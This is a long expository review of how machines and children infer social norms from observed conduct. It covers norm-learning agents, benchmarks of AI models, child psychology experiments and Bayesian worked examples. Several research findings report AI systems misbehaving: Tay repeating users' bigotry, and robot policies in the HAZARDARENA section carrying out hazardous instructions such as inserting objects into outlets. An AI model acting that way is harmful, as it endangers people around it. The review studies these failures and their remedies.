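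Kim and colleagues point out, however, that even varied demonstrations cannot distinguish between two constraints that differ only in situations the expert never enters. They prove that a learner can identify an arbitrary constraint exactly if it has as many different expert policies as there are combinations of situation and action, and the constraint limits the expert in each policy. For Scobee and Sastry's grid, which has eight possible moves, that is 648 policies. Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery the wrong goal for realistic problems and aim instead for an agent that performs as well as the expert and is about as safe. Such an agent can behave acceptably without having learned the rule, but it may break the rule when a new task takes it into situations the expert never entered.

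A more cautious algorithm can permit too much instead. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) analyses which parts of a constraint a learner can recover, and presents a method that forbids only things that the true constraint also forbids, but may miss some of them.

### Rules that simulated agents learn by watching

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) extends the inference from a single expert to a small society. Simulated agents collect apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Three experienced agents follow five rules. For example, they mustn't take apples from another agent's territory, and the cleaner must clean the river when it is more than 30 percent polluted. No agent praises or punishes another. A newcomer joins them with little belief in any of 68 candidate rules and watches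 for 300 steps. For each candidate, it works out how agents pursuing their own rewards would act if the rule were in force, compares that with what they do, and updates the rule's probability.

By the end, the newcomer was at least 95 percent sure of 83 percent of the real rules, on average. Oldenburg and Tan contrast its 300 steps with the millions that trial-and-error methods need. But only 32 percent of the rules it adopted were real, or roughly four real rules and nine mistaken ones. Watching for longer lowered that share. A quarter of the way through, 47 percent of the rules it had adopted were real, though it had found only 25 percent of the real rules. When the experienced agents followed just one rule, 6 percent of the rules the newcomer adopted were real.

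Some of the mistakes are less serious than they sound, because the candidate rules overlapped. A newcomer that learns to act when the river is 30 percent polluted may also adopt a redundant rule about 40 percent. But in some runs the newcomer wrongly concluded that agents mustn't move when the river was more than 55 percent polluted. Nobody had moved then because the cleaner never let the river get that dirty.

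Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer also missed a real rule. Farmers had to pay the cleaner in apples, but they had to chase the cleaner to do so and often failed. After 300 steps the newcomer put the probability of this rule at only 0.4 on average. A human who saw a farmer chasing a cleaner with an apple in hand would probably have guessed that the farmer owed something. The newcomer counted the missed payment as evidence against the rule because it could not recognise an attempt.

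Learning is this fast partly because the newcomer assumes that everyone already knows and follows the same norms, so it can pool evidence from all the agents without working out what each one believes. With real video this assumption could easily be false. If half the footage comes from a city where people stand on the left of escalators and half from a city where they stand on the right, a learner that assumes one shared norm will conclude that there is no norm. The assumption can also create norms. When Oldenburg and Tan put three learners together with no established rules, the learners tried out rules they half believed in, took one another's compliance as evidence, and settled on a shared set of rules, many of which served no purpose.

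In another experiment, agents died and inexperienced ones replaced them. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations died out even when agents lived for 600. Oldenburg and Tan explain this partly by roles, since a new cleaner can learn a cleaner's duties only from the one other cleaner. The prohibition probably also survived because obeying it means giving up apples that every agent wants, which is conspicuous.

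### What current models learn from compliance

Oldenburg and Tan gave their agent a list of candidate rules and a model of what the others wanted. General-purpose AI models have to come up with both for themselves. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed such models in simulated cafés and shops, each with an arbitrary hidden rule, such as which door to leave by or how to queue. A model spent 200 steps among agents who mostly followed the rule, and a red X appeared on any agent who broke it. The model then had to complete new tasks there without breaking the rule.

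The best model, Claude Opus 5, managed this in 55.3 percent of trials. GPT-5.6 Sol managed it in 44.0 percent, but in 90.7 percent when the researchers told it the rule, so most of its difficulty was in learning the rule rather than following it. The models' stated beliefs about the rule improved most after they broke it themselves, less after they saw others break it, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It kept this belief while other agents made 173 unpenalized moves that contradicted it, and dropped it only after being penalized itself.

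A small response to any one compliant move is reasonable, because most moves fit many possible rules, but ignoring 173 contrary moves is not. Most human participants said they relied on watching others at least as much as on their own mistakes, though this is only their own account. The best human results for each rule averaged 88 percent, which somewhat overstates typical human performance because it leaves out everyone who did worse.

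The models did better at telling a rule from a habit. Li and colleagues took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other agents an unrelated habit. The model never mistook the habit for the rule, and still scored perfectly on six of the eight. However, it had the red Xs to help it, and silent footage of people complying would have no equivalent. Further training may not be a quick remedy either. When Li and colleagues trained a small model on related exercises, its success rate on unfamiliar rules rose from 0 to 13.7 percent, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

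### What a group expects and what is right

Even an agent that did all this well might still seem to face a barrier that better learning could not remove. David Hume observed in 1739 that purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what ought to be. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies this to every method that trains AI on records of human behaviour. A person may pick one option over another out of deep ethical commitment, whim, conformity or a misunderstanding of the options, and the record is identical in each case. The paper concludes that no amount of behavioural data can resolve the ambiguity.

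That conclusion is right about what people ought to do but too strong about why they do it. Whether a diner returns her tray out of conviction or convenience is a factual question that more observation can help answer. Someone could watch what she does when she is late, or after the staff have moved the rack to the far end of the room. But no record of her behaviour will settle whether she ought to return it.

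Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, illustrate the fallacy of inferring what is ethical from what people do with an argument nobody would accept, "few people are honest, therefore dishonesty is ethical." But they see no fallacy in treating what a system learns from people's choices as a summary of what a culture prefers. "People in this cafeteria expect one another to return their trays" is also a factual claim about what some people think, like a claim about their religion. An agent can infer it from conduct without committing the fallacy, though the inference could still be mistaken.

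An agent that sees people return their trays in a cafeteria needs another premise to conclude "I ought to return my tray", such as that visitors should follow harmless local customs. Watching the cafeteria won't justify that premise. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker consider the broadest premise that would suffice, that machines ought to reflect the values they observe in people, and reject it because people regularly behave badly. Most cheat a little, and whole societies have practised slavery. Even a good result can depend on where a machine learned. They describe a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by observing pedestrians, and suggest that it might have learned to jostle if trained on a crowded New York street.

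None of this is a reason to prefer text to video. To a learner, a written condemnation of slavery is a fact about what somebody wrote, and other people wrote defences of slavery. Text contains principles that a learner could use as the missing premise, but the learner would still need a reason to accept one principle and reject its rivals.

### Olson's argument from luck

Olson (2022) argues in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* that systems which learn norms purely from data get them right only when they happen to get good data. His example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the people it talked to on Twitter. Within hours it was repeating their bigotry, and Microsoft shut it down the same day.

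Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, gives the full argument using Gullible Joe, a character from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. Joe believes whatever his friends tell him. As a joke, they tell him that the moon is made of cheese, and to everyone's surprise it turns out to be true. Joe's belief was true, but he didn't know that the moon was made of cheese, because he would have believed his friends even if it weren't. Olson calls a way of forming beliefs safe if it could not easily have produced a false belief in similar circumstances.

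Olson assumes that some moral claims are objectively true, including that harming people is wrong. An AI system that learns this from its trainers has a true but unsafe belief, because the trainers could easily have been trolls, tired or joking, and the system would then have learned the opposite by the same method. Someone with an unsafe belief about the moon could check it by looking, but Olson argues that no perception can confirm a norm in this way. People who disagree about a norm have to appeal to more basic norms until they reach some that they share. He concludes that engineers should give the system a few of these shared norms as axioms.

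The argument applies directly to video. An agent trained on video from a kind workplace might learn not to shout at apprentices, while the same agent trained on video from a cruel one might learn to shout at them.

Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, tested the proposal on a program that learns from statements about what people should do. They reversed every judgement in its training data, so that hitting people became obligatory. Without axioms, the program then misjudged all 34 moral cases. With five axioms, including one against harm and one in favour of helping, it got 28 right. It also accepted 74 of the 75 reversed conventions, such as eating with one's fingers, as it should. Its six errors on the moral cases all concerned duties to act, such as helping the injured, which it could not derive from a general duty to help. The result shows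 that correct axioms can protect a learner from bad data.

Olson raises the objection that engineers choose the axioms, and other engineers might have chosen different ones, so the system still depends on luck in who taught it. He answers that very abstract principles depend less on any particular society. He also admits that choosing the axioms is an unsolved problem, since even a rule against harm needs an exception for surgeons.

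The best reply to Olson uses his own definition of safety. An agent that has watched the cafeteria and concluded that people there expect trays to be returned holds a belief about those people. Without that norm, fewer of them would have returned their trays, and the agent would have reached a different conclusion. So as long as the footage is genuine and representative, its belief isn't true by luck. Olson separates what a population thinks should be done from what should be done, and his argument applies only to an agent that mistakes the first for the second.

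This reply doesn't cover prohibitions on acts that few people want to commit. Footage of diners leaving one another's food alone would look almost the same whether or not anyone minded having their food taken. If an agent concluded from the footage that the group forbids taking food, it would be right only by luck, even about the group's own rules.

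## What children and machines learn from conduct nobody explains

The newcomer to the cafeteria had to see several diners return their trays before he could be fairly sure of a norm. Three-year-olds sometimes infer a norm after seeing one adult do something once. They then object when somebody does it differently, even if the adult made the action up on the spot and no such norm exists.

### Three-year-olds who see an action once

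In *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) tested 64 German-speaking children of about three. Each child watched an adult do something with unfamiliar objects, such as using a suction head to push a building block across a foam board until it fell into a gutter. The child then had a turn. Finally Max, a hand puppet who had been asleep until then, got the block into the gutter by tilting the board. Nobody said that there was a right way to do it or gave the activity a name. The researchers counted how many of the four tasks the child objected in, for example by saying "No! It does not go like this!"

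Children objected more often when the adult seemed to know what he was doing. With half the children, he handled the objects as if he knew them and went straight to the action, and those children objected in an average of 2.47 of the four tasks. With the other half, he looked puzzled and seemed to be improvising, and those children objected in an average of 1.13. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the children may have taken his confidence as a sign that people in general use the objects that way.

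The children objected equally often whether or not the adult was teaching them. Some had an adult who called them by name and made eye contact, while others saw a stranger perform the same action at a separate table without looking at them. This counts against the theory of natural pedagogy, proposed by the psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely, in which signals like eye contact lead a child to treat what follows as general knowledge. The result is mildly encouraging for learning from video, since people on film seldom address the viewer, but these children watched the adult in person.

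Even the improvised actions drew objections in more than a quarter of the tasks. One possible reason is the warm-up, in which Max made obvious mistakes, such as drawing with the wrong end of a pencil, and the children had a chance to correct him. Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, then compared improvised actions with accidents. Each of their two experiments had 48 three-year-olds, 16 in each of three conditions. In the first, the adult took the objects out of her own bag. In the second, the objects were junk that an adult found on the child's chair and threw into a trash bag. Later an adult rummaged in the bag, laughed at what came out, and did something pointless with it, such as pulling a piece of bark towards her with a hooked branch. The puppet then pulled the bark with the branch held a different way. The table gives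 the average number of tasks, out of four, in which children objected.

| How the child saw the action | Objects from the adult's bag | Junk from the trash bag |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogical: the adult looked at the child, said "Look!" and did it | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| Intentional: a stranger did it on purpose at a nearby table | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| Accidental: the stranger made the same movement by mistake and said "Oops!" | 0.38 | 0.19 |

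In both experiments, children objected significantly more after deliberate actions than after accidents, and about equally often whether or not the adult was addressing them. The warm-up can't explain why they objected more to deliberate actions, because it was the same for everyone. The movement and its result were also the same in the deliberate and accidental conditions, and only the adult's apparent intention differed.

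No custom governs how to pull bark with a branch, so if the children thought that Max had broken a rule, they had supplied the rule themselves. Schmidt and colleagues call this tendency promiscuous normativity, but they don't think that children treat every deliberate action this way. The actions in this study had no visible purpose, which may have made them look like something done for its own sake, as in a game.

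The rates are low, with children objecting in only about a fifth of the tasks in the intentional condition with the junk. Shyness may have lowered the figure, but the researchers may also have raised it by excluding three children in each experiment who had not corrected or helped the puppet in the warm-up. "Protest" also included milder responses than "You should not do it this way!", such as showing Max the adult's method or telling an adult "He does it differently!" Some children who gave these milder responses may have noticed a difference without thinking that it was wrong.

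An observer using Bayes' rule would infer a norm this quickly only if he already thought one was likely. That expectation produces false rules, but it may still suit a small child. If she wrongly believes there is a right way to pull bark, she loses almost nothing by sticking to it, and adults can correct her.

### Why children copy pointless steps

A child might instead protest against Max's method because she thinks only the adult's method works, much as she would protest if he tried to open a door with the wrong key.

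Psychologists have studied this possibility through over-imitation, in which people copy steps that contribute nothing to the result. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* recounts how Horner and Whiten discovered it when they showed three- and four-year-olds how to get a reward out of a transparent puzzle box. The children copied even the steps that had no visible connection with the reward. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans skip such steps once they recognise them as irrelevant. In humans the habit appears between 18 months and three years, according to *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation*, and grows stronger into adulthood. Theorists of cultural evolution value it because it lets people learn conventions and rituals, which nobody could work out by experimenting alone.

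Over-imitation has nothing to do with norms if children copy useless steps because they misunderstand how the box works and believe the steps are necessary. According to one version of this account, the automatic coding hypothesis, children treat whatever an adult does on purpose as causally necessary. This would also explain why the children in the 2016 experiments mostly ignored accidents. Other psychologists think children copy useless steps because they believe that is how the task is supposed to be done, or because they want to get on with the person who showed them.

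All these accounts predict copying, so copying alone can't distinguish between them. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2015) set out predictions that can. If children see the useless step as part of a norm, they should object when somebody else leaves it out. They should also copy and object less often in a different setting, because norms apply to particular settings. A child who thinks the step helps to open the box has no such reason to drop it elsewhere. Keupp and colleagues found less over-imitation when the setting changed. An earlier study by Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) also favoured the norm account over explanations based on causal confusion or the wish to get on with the demonstrator.

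The protest experiments support the same conclusion. Children watched Max get much the same result by another method, so they could see that the adult's method was not the only one that worked. In the 2011 experiment, both groups of children watched deliberate actions, and the automatic coding hypothesis does not distinguish between them. Yet the children who watched the confident adult objected more than twice as often as the other group. A defender of the hypothesis could answer that a confident adult is also a better guide to how things work.

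The best evidence on the other side comes from *Social Learning in the Real-World*, which describes children and adults who over-imitated without any social interaction and without knowing they were in an experiment. The paper argues that social explanations can't easily account for this, and suggests instead that people copy everything at first and drop the useless parts as they gain experience. The finding is a serious problem for the idea that people copy to please someone, but less of a problem for the idea that they copy to follow norms, since people often follow norms when nobody is looking.

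Children may also copy unnecessary actions without inferring a norm or misunderstanding what causes what. *The role of context in "overimitation"* argues that when people can't see what a deliberate movement is for, they take the movement itself to be the goal. A child who sees a woman tap a box twice before opening it may conclude that she wanted to tap it. The child would then copy the taps without thinking that anyone else had to.

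Several of these processes probably operate together, so copying is weak evidence that a learner has understood a norm. Copying also does not reliably separate good models from bad ones. In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, children imitated antisocial and prosocial models equally, and preferred the prosocial ones only after becoming aware that the task had more than one solution.

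### Older children in an unfamiliar neighbourhood

In *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025) used examples of conduct that helps or harms other people. They showed 99 children aged nine to eleven from the Boston area a slideshow of eleven scenes from a place called Neighborhood X. Half the children saw a girl wait her turn for the slide and a woman return money that someone had dropped. The other half saw the same girl push in and the same woman pocket the money.

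The children then estimated how many residents would do five things, three of which were not in the slideshow: recycling, carrying groceries for an elderly neighbour, and keeping a package meant for another household. Those who had seen the bad version thought about half the residents would do the bad things and only a minority would do the good ones. Those who had seen the good version rated Neighborhood X slightly above their own. The two groups also gave different estimates for the three behaviours neither had seen, so a few pictures were enough to give them a general impression of the place.

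The slideshow also affected how the children behaved. Each child divided 13 quarters with an anonymous child from their own neighbourhood, and later did the same with one from Neighborhood X. The median amount given to the child from Neighborhood X was five quarters after the bad version and six after the good version. The median given to the child from home was also six. The effect was confined to Neighborhood X. When the researchers later asked for help with a tedious task, the children's willingness depended on how they saw their own neighbourhood, not on which slideshow they had watched.

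The children's own opinions of the five behaviours didn't change. They learned that littering was common in Neighborhood X without concluding that it was all right, and an agent trained on video would have to draw the same distinction. But a nine-year-old has already heard a good deal about littering, so she did not need the slideshow to learn that it was wrong. The questions also covered only what the child thought of each act, not whether the residents minded it. The study therefore measured the descriptive norm that children inferred for the neighbourhood, but not any injunctive norm they may have inferred.

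Every picture in the slideshow also had a caption, such as "We saw this girl cut in line for the slide". One caption stated a rule by mentioning a sign that told people to take one candy, and the words "cut in line" and "litter" come close to naming a violation. From the pictures alone, a child might not have realized that the money belonged to somebody else.

Schroeder and colleagues admit that some children may have given less in order to punish the residents rather than to behave like them. If the children were trying to fit in, the result is a warning about learning from conduct, because even those who still disapproved of the neighbourhood's habits gave less there after very little exposure to them.

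### Agents that learned how generous players were

Programs can also learn how generous a group of people is, at least in a simple game. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues at the University of Washington (2025) recorded 300 American adults playing a cooking game. Of these, 190 described themselves as White and 110 as Latino. Each player made onion soup in one half of a kitchen, while a second cook in the other half had to walk much farther for onions and sometimes called for help. Players weren't told that this cook was a computer program. They could leave onions for it on a counter between the two halves, but doing so left them less time to make soup. In the first round, Latino players shared 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White players shared 0.14.

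The agents learned from these players through a record of the game, not video. The researchers had reduced each step to 18 numbers, which covered the player's position and direction, and facts such as whether there was an onion on the shared counter and whether the other cook was holding one. The agents therefore didn't have to recognise an onion or a person in need. By choosing these numbers, the researchers had also roughly selected the information relevant to generosity.

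The training data consisted of 2,958 short sequences, each running from the moment a player picked up an onion to the moment he or she put it down. In 476 of them, or 16 percent, the onion went to the other cook. Oliveira and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to infer the players' rewards. A small neural network assigned a reward to each state of the game, and an agent learned to collect as much of that reward as it could. The software then compared the agent's behaviour with that of the people and changed the reward for each state in the direction of

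μ(people) − μ(agent)

where μ is how often each is expected to be in that state. If people left onions on the shared counter more often than the agent did, the reward for having an onion there went up. After many repetitions, the agent behaved much like the players it had learned from.

The researchers measured each agent's generosity by dividing the average reward along a sharing route by the average reward along a cooking route. The ratio was higher for the agent trained on Latino players. Without further training, it was also higher in each of six new kitchens, some of which made sharing harder.

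The agents' transfer to a different task is less impressive because people did the hard part, which was recognising that an onion in one game plays the part of money in another. In the second game, Keep or Donate, an agent with a good income decides at every step whether to give one unit of money to a poorer one. The researchers matched "other agent has onion" to "other agent has the resource" and "onions in pot" to "I have the resource" by hand, then carried over the rewards from the kitchen. The agent's own money was worth 1 to it, and the other agent's money was worth 0.27 after training on Latino players and 0.08 after training on White players, so the agent trained on Latino players donated more. Oliveira and colleagues leave for future work whether Latino and White people would differ in the same way if they played Keep or Donate themselves.

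The agents may not have learned a cultural difference, either. Women made up 78 percent of the White players and 52 percent of the Latino players, and the researchers note that gender and political leaning may also have influenced sharing. Players who received onions from the other cook in the second round shared more in the third, while those who received none hardly changed, but the agents learned only from the first round.

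In any case, the agents learned a preference. Inverse reinforcement learning, as used here, explains sharing by treating it as rewarding. Unlike Tan and Ong's model, it does not separately represent norms that people follow reluctantly, so it would infer the same rewards from players who shared out of duty as from players who enjoyed it. The difference would show when someone else played selfishly, because an agent that merely values sharing has no reason to think that a player who keeps all her onions has done anything wrong.

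### Robots trained only on safe demonstrations

The players in the kitchen sometimes shared and sometimes didn't, so the agents could learn from the difference. Robots usually learn from people or programs performing tasks correctly. In *HAZARDARENA*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined what a robot learns about hazards from demonstrations that contain none.

Researchers built pairs of tasks that require similar movements, with one task in each pair safe and the other hazardous. In one pair, a robot puts a portable battery on either a tray or a stovetop. In another, it inserts an object into either a harmless slot or a power socket. The researchers trained four vision-language-action models on 1,000 simulated demonstrations of ten safe tasks, then instructed them to do the hazardous versions. As training made the models better at the safe tasks, it also made them better at carrying out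 the hazardous ones.

A robot that drops a knife out of clumsiness can look safe, so Chen and colleagues also recorded how often a robot reached the point where harm was imminent, whether or not it completed the task. In simulation, a model called π0 completed 36 percent of the safe tasks and 33 percent of the hazardous ones, but it reached the point of imminent harm in 61 percent of the hazardous trials. In the power socket task, it reached that point slightly more often than it reached the corresponding point in the safe version.

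The same thing happened when π0 controlled a real robot arm, with a soft mannequin standing in for a baby. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the robot completed the task. The last two columns give the results after it learned to refuse from further examples.

| Task | Safe version | Hazardous version | Safe, with refusal training | Hazardous, with refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
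| Handing something to a baby | 89 | 82 | 83 | 0 |
| Inserting something into an outlet | 33 | 25 | 33 | 1 |
| Discarding a cigarette | 37 | 33 | 55 | 0 |
| Mixing cleaners | 29 | 17 | 31 | 1 |
| Discarding valuables | 42 | 41 | 35 | 0 |
| Average | 46.0 | 39.6 | 47.4 | 0.4 |

A thousand demonstrations of correct handling gave the models almost no evidence of a rule against the hazardous act, just as watching diners leave one another's food alone for a month would give an observer little evidence of a rule against taking it.

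However, this was instructed robot data, not internet video. Each demonstration came with the robot's movements and a written instruction, and in the tests the instruction told the robot to do the hazardous thing. An agent trained on household footage without instructions would have seen hardly anyone hand a knife to a baby and might never do it unprompted. The results show that safe demonstrations don't teach a robot to disobey a bad instruction, but they don't show whether it would misbehave on its own.

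A lack of text alone can't explain the failure either. Vision-language-action models are built on models trained on a great deal of text, and Chen and colleagues found that such models can recognize some hazards. They had a separate vision-language model judge whether each task was safe. Given both the picture and the instruction, it caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard, but missed every case of someone's property being thrown away or damaged. The researchers suspect that training on actions suppresses or bypasses this knowledge. The judge caught only 24 percent of hazards from the picture alone, compared with 92 percent from the instruction alone. The lower figure is a poor measure of what pictures can teach, because it is hard to tell whether a task is dangerous without knowing what the robot is about to do.

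Chen and colleagues included one refusal in the training data for every safe demonstration. In each refusal, the robot receives a hazardous instruction, starts normally, moves towards the objects, and returns to its resting position before any harm is imminent. On the real robot, this training cut the rate of completed hazards from 39.6 to 0.4 percent without making the robot worse at the safe tasks overall. In simulation, π0's rate fell from 33 to 4 percent. The remaining failures in simulation were mostly in pairs where the safe and hazardous scenes looked nearly alike, including the baby task, which did not cause this problem on the real robot. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models had partly learned what a hazardous task looks like but had not learned what makes it hazardous.

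Refusals work because they show a robot that has been told to act and is able to, but stops. Ordinary footage of compliance leaves this out. The refusal is evidence of a prohibition for the same reason that it is when people in a hurry walk round a lawn instead of across it. Film sometimes shows people stopping themselves, as when someone reaches for the last slice of cake and then pulls back, but such moments are brief and a viewer has to recognise the temptation. Chen and colleagues generated the refusals from the same kind of paired scenes that they used for testing, so the results provide little evidence about hazards for which a robot has no refusals to learn from.

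### Social behaviour in generated video

Video generators bear more directly on the question of what footage teaches, because their main task is to produce plausible footage. In *SVBench*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested eight of them on 15 situations from psychology research. The prompts describe a scene but leave out what ought to happen next. In one, a woman repeatedly tries and fails to reach a pen under a table while a boy stands nearby watching, and a good video would show the boy helping her.

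Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered five yes-or-no questions about each video: whether it showed the intended social behaviour, followed the prompt, made social sense, included cues such as gaze, and looked physically plausible. The score is the percentage of yes answers. The table compares the two best models, OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro and Google's Veo 3.1, with the best publicly downloadable model, Wan2.2.

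| Situation | Sora 2 Pro | Veo 3.1 | Wan2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queueing | 82.5 | 75.6 | 20.0 |
| Keeping a suitable distance | 65.0 | 45.0 | 22.2 |
| Showing concern for someone in distress | 100.0 | 100.0 | 66.7 |
| All 15 situations | 79.6 | 72.4 | 48.3 |

A video can score 20 percent just by looking physically plausible, so that score may not show any grasp of social norms. The low scores for distance are surprising, because almost any footage of a public place shows how far apart people stand, which should make this one of the easiest norms to learn from video. The models may not have learned it, or they may have had trouble showing it as the prompt required, and a combined score can't distinguish between the two. When ten people rated 160 of the videos, they ranked the models much as Gemini did, but they were stricter about whether the behaviour made social sense. The models are from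 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

Even a perfect score on *SVBench* wouldn't show whether a model had learned social norms from footage or from captions, because text-to-video models train on both. A model trained on thousands of clips captioned "people waiting in line at a bakery," for example, would have learned about queuing partly from text.

A convincing queue is also evidence only that the model has learned a descriptive norm. To show that it had learned the injunctive norm, the model would have to continue a scene in which somebody pushes in by showing that the others disapprove. Peng and colleagues designed a task on how people respond to a violation, but left it out of their main test because it needs a longer video than the models could produce.

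None of these three groups trained an agent on video alone and then tested whether it followed a norm. Oliveira and colleagues used game records, and Chen and colleagues used robot demonstrations with instructions. Peng and colleagues tested generators, which depict conduct but don't have to act. Their results are therefore indirect evidence about agents that learn only from footage.

### What children assume and an imitating policy does not

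A policy is the part of an agent that chooses its actions. An imitating policy learns to choose whatever the demonstrator chose, by minimising

−Σ log π(a | o, x)

where a is the demonstrator's action, o is what the camera shows, x is the instruction if there is one, and π is the probability that the policy gives to the action. The sum runs over every step of every demonstration. A step counts the same whether the demonstrator took it out of duty, from habit or by mistake.

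Children treat accidental and deliberate acts differently. The stranger who said "Oops!" moved the bark exactly as the deliberate one did, but hardly any child insisted that Max follow her example. A policy trained to imitate both strangers would have the same movement to reproduce. It could learn to distinguish accidents from deliberate acts if that helped it predict what people did next, but nothing in the formula makes an accident a worse example to follow.

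Children also apply what they have seen to other people. Whether they object to Max depends partly on whether they copied the adult's action themselves, since the few who hadn't copied it at all almost never objected. But the adult's manner also mattered when Schmidt and colleagues, in 2011, looked only at tasks in which the child had copied the action in full. Children objected in 70 percent of those tasks when the adult had acted confidently and in 42 percent when the adult had improvised. Children who had copied equally well therefore differed in how binding they thought the action was on Max.

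A policy trained by imitation learns only to copy, so it produces actions for its own body but does not judge Max's. An engineer could calculate the probability of Max's action under the policy and treat a low value as disapproval. But a low probability means only that the action is unusual, and an unusual action, such as watering a lawn in the rain, may break no rule.

Before most of them can talk, infants also seem to expect a group to approve of people who act like everyone else. Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, measured the pupils of 11-month-olds, which widen when something surprises them. The infants showed surprise when a group disapproved of someone who acted like the others, and when it approved of someone who acted differently. This expectation is a useful first guess, but it would be wrong in Cialdini's littered parking garage, where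 the litter suggested that many people did something generally disapproved of. The finding is also modest, because an infant can expect a group to disapprove of someone without thinking that he did wrong.

Children also connect norms with particular settings. They copied useless steps less when the setting changed, and what they learned about Neighborhood X affected how they treated its residents but not how they treated the researchers. A robot's policy receives the setting through camera images, but nothing in its training marks which parts of the setting matter. A robot that has learned to hand over a toy may therefore treat a knife the same way.

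Children seem to learn much better than machines from unexplained conduct, perhaps partly because they have had so much other conduct explained to them. By the age of three, a child has heard thousands of instructions and reprimands, and she may expect the bark to have a rule because so many other things in her life turned out to have one. The experiments show what children make of one unexplained action after years of explained ones. The closest machine equivalent is a model pretrained on text that then learns from silent footage, rather than one trained only on silent footage. Infants of 11 months have had less explanation, though they too have heard adults say no.

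Engineers can build some of these assumptions into a program. Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer started by assuming that everyone around it followed the same rules. Like the three-year-olds, it learned quickly but also inferred rules that did not exist. A child who wrongly thinks there is only one acceptable way to pull bark will probably drop the idea after trying other ways and finding that nobody minds. Watching more people pull bark the way she expects would only strengthen her belief.

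## Learning from how people react when a norm is broken

Suppose a newcomer to a cafeteria sees a man leave his tray on the table, and a woman nearby stares at him and shakes her head. The abandoned tray is evidence against a norm of clearing one's tray, because people leave trays more often where nobody minds. But the woman's reaction suggests that the norm exists, since people seldom rebuke a stranger for something they don't mind.

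### How much a rebuke is worth

Suppose an abandoned tray draws a rebuke with probability 0.3 if there is a norm and 0.01 if there isn't. As before, diners leave their trays with probability 0.1 under a norm and 0.7 without one, and the newcomer starts at a probability of 0.2, or odds of 0.25. After one rebuked violation the odds are

0.25 × (0.1 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 × 0.01) ≈ 1.07

and the probability of a norm is about 0.52. If nobody reacts, the odds are

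0.25 × (0.1 × 0.7) ÷ (0.7 × 0.99) ≈ 0.025

and the probability is about 0.02.

The rebuke on its own multiplies the odds by 30, whereas a returned tray only triples them. Silence lowers the odds by only about 29 percent, because most people say nothing even when they mind. The rest of the fall comes from the abandoned tray itself. After five returned trays and an abandoned one, the newcomer's probability was 0.90. A rebuke would then raise it above 0.99, while silence would lower it only to 0.86.

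Rebukes help most where compliance is weak evidence of a norm. If the rack stands beside the only exit, so that 80 percent of diners would use it anyway, five returned trays raise the probability of a norm from 0.2 to only about 0.31, while one rebuked violation raises it to about 0.79. A bystander's rebuke would be just as informative for acts that hardly anyone wants to commit, such as taking a stranger's chips. A complaint from the owner of the chips is weaker evidence of a norm, since he may only have wanted to eat them.

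This inference depends on knowing how often people appear to rebuke others when no norm exists. The woman may have been shaking her head at something her friend said. If coincidences like that follow 10 percent of abandoned trays rather than 1 percent, the same scene lowers the probability of a norm from 0.2 to about 0.10, because her gesture is then weaker evidence for a norm than the abandoned tray is against one. She may also have objected to the man shouting into his phone, and to check this the newcomer needs to see how people react when somebody leaves a tray quietly. A lack of reaction is ambiguous too, and is no evidence at all if nobody noticed the tray. Since footage seldom shows sanctions, a learner will often have to settle such questions from one or two examples.

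### What children did after seeing someone punished

In 1965 the psychologist Albert Bandura published an experiment in which children watched a film of an adult attacking an inflatable doll. *The Bobo Doll Studies & Media Violence*, a chapter of the open textbook *Psychology of Learning*, describes three versions of the film. In one, a second adult called the attacker a "strong champion" and gave them candy and soft drinks. In another, the second adult called the attacker a "big bully" and spanked them with a rolled-up magazine. In the third, the attack had no consequences.

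The children could then play freely with the doll. Those who had seen the attack punished copied it less than the others, while those who had seen no consequences copied it as much as those who had seen it rewarded. According to UTEP's *Albert Bandura*, the experimenters next offered stickers and juice for every act a child could reproduce, and all three groups performed equally well. The children who had held back had therefore learned the attack as thoroughly as the rest, and seeing the punishment had changed only whether they chose to copy it.

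It is less clear what the punishment taught them about a rule. A child may hold back because she thinks hitting the doll is wrong, or because she doesn't want a spanking. Her willingness to hit it for juice seems to favour the second explanation, but an adult who offers juice for hitting a doll is also giving permission. The film also contained moral commentary, since "bully" is a word of blame, and the experiment can't separate the word's effect from that of the spanking.

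In *Social Learning Theory*, Bandura later explained the effect of such films partly by the information they provide. Observers learn which acts are likely to meet with approval or disapproval by seeing what happens to other people. Children who see someone get away with an act that adults normally disapprove of tend to copy it as readily as an act that earns a reward, and Bandura suggests that the absence of punishment makes the act seem permitted. The newcomer makes the same inference when nobody reacts to the abandoned tray. An AI model trained on television drama could easily make the same inference about violence.

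The reaction can also come from the person who broke the rule. Bandura describes a study in which children watched a filmed woman or girl respond to her own transgressions. Of the children who saw her approve of herself, 80 percent later handled toys they had been told not to touch, compared with 20 percent of those who saw her criticise herself. If a guilty look has a similar effect, it could help a learner in the many scenes where nobody else reacts.

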